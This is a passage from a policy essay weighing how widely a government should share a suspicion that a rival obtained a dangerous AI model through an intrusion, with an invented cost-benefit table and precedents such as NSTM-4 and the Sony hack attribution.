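These are good reasons to tell more people, but most of them don't need to know who the rival is. The bank needs to know that a hostile actor may have a dangerous model, and the other developers need to know how the intruder got in. That makes intermediate steps attractive. The numbers below are again invented, and each B counts only the benefit that the steps above it haven't already produced.

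| Step | C | B | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the developer in private | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Brief several other developers in private | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Publish the suspicion without naming the rival | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Name the rival in public | 45 | 5 | 90% |

With these numbers, the 17% suspicion would justify briefing other developers as well as the victim. The main drawback is a greater risk of leaks. If each of five companies has a 2% chance of leaking the warning, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The government can describe only the method of entry and how to look for it, without naming the victim or the rival. If it knows nothing about the method, the briefing is much less useful and B should be lower.

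Publishing a suspicion without naming the rival avoids accusing it directly, but can spread suspicion to innocent companies. In NSTM-4, Kratsios blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" and named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. Readers could apply that description to any Chinese developer. The omission also protected the suspects only briefly, because the next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

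Officials sometimes brief journalists anonymously instead of accusing a culprit openly. Before the FBI's statement on Sony, several news organisations reported, at almost the same time, that the NSA had concluded North Korea was responsible. *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?* infers from the timing that this was an official announcement made anonymously. An anonymous briefing should meet the same 90% threshold as an open accusation, because it does much the same harm to an innocent company and nobody is held accountable for the mistake.
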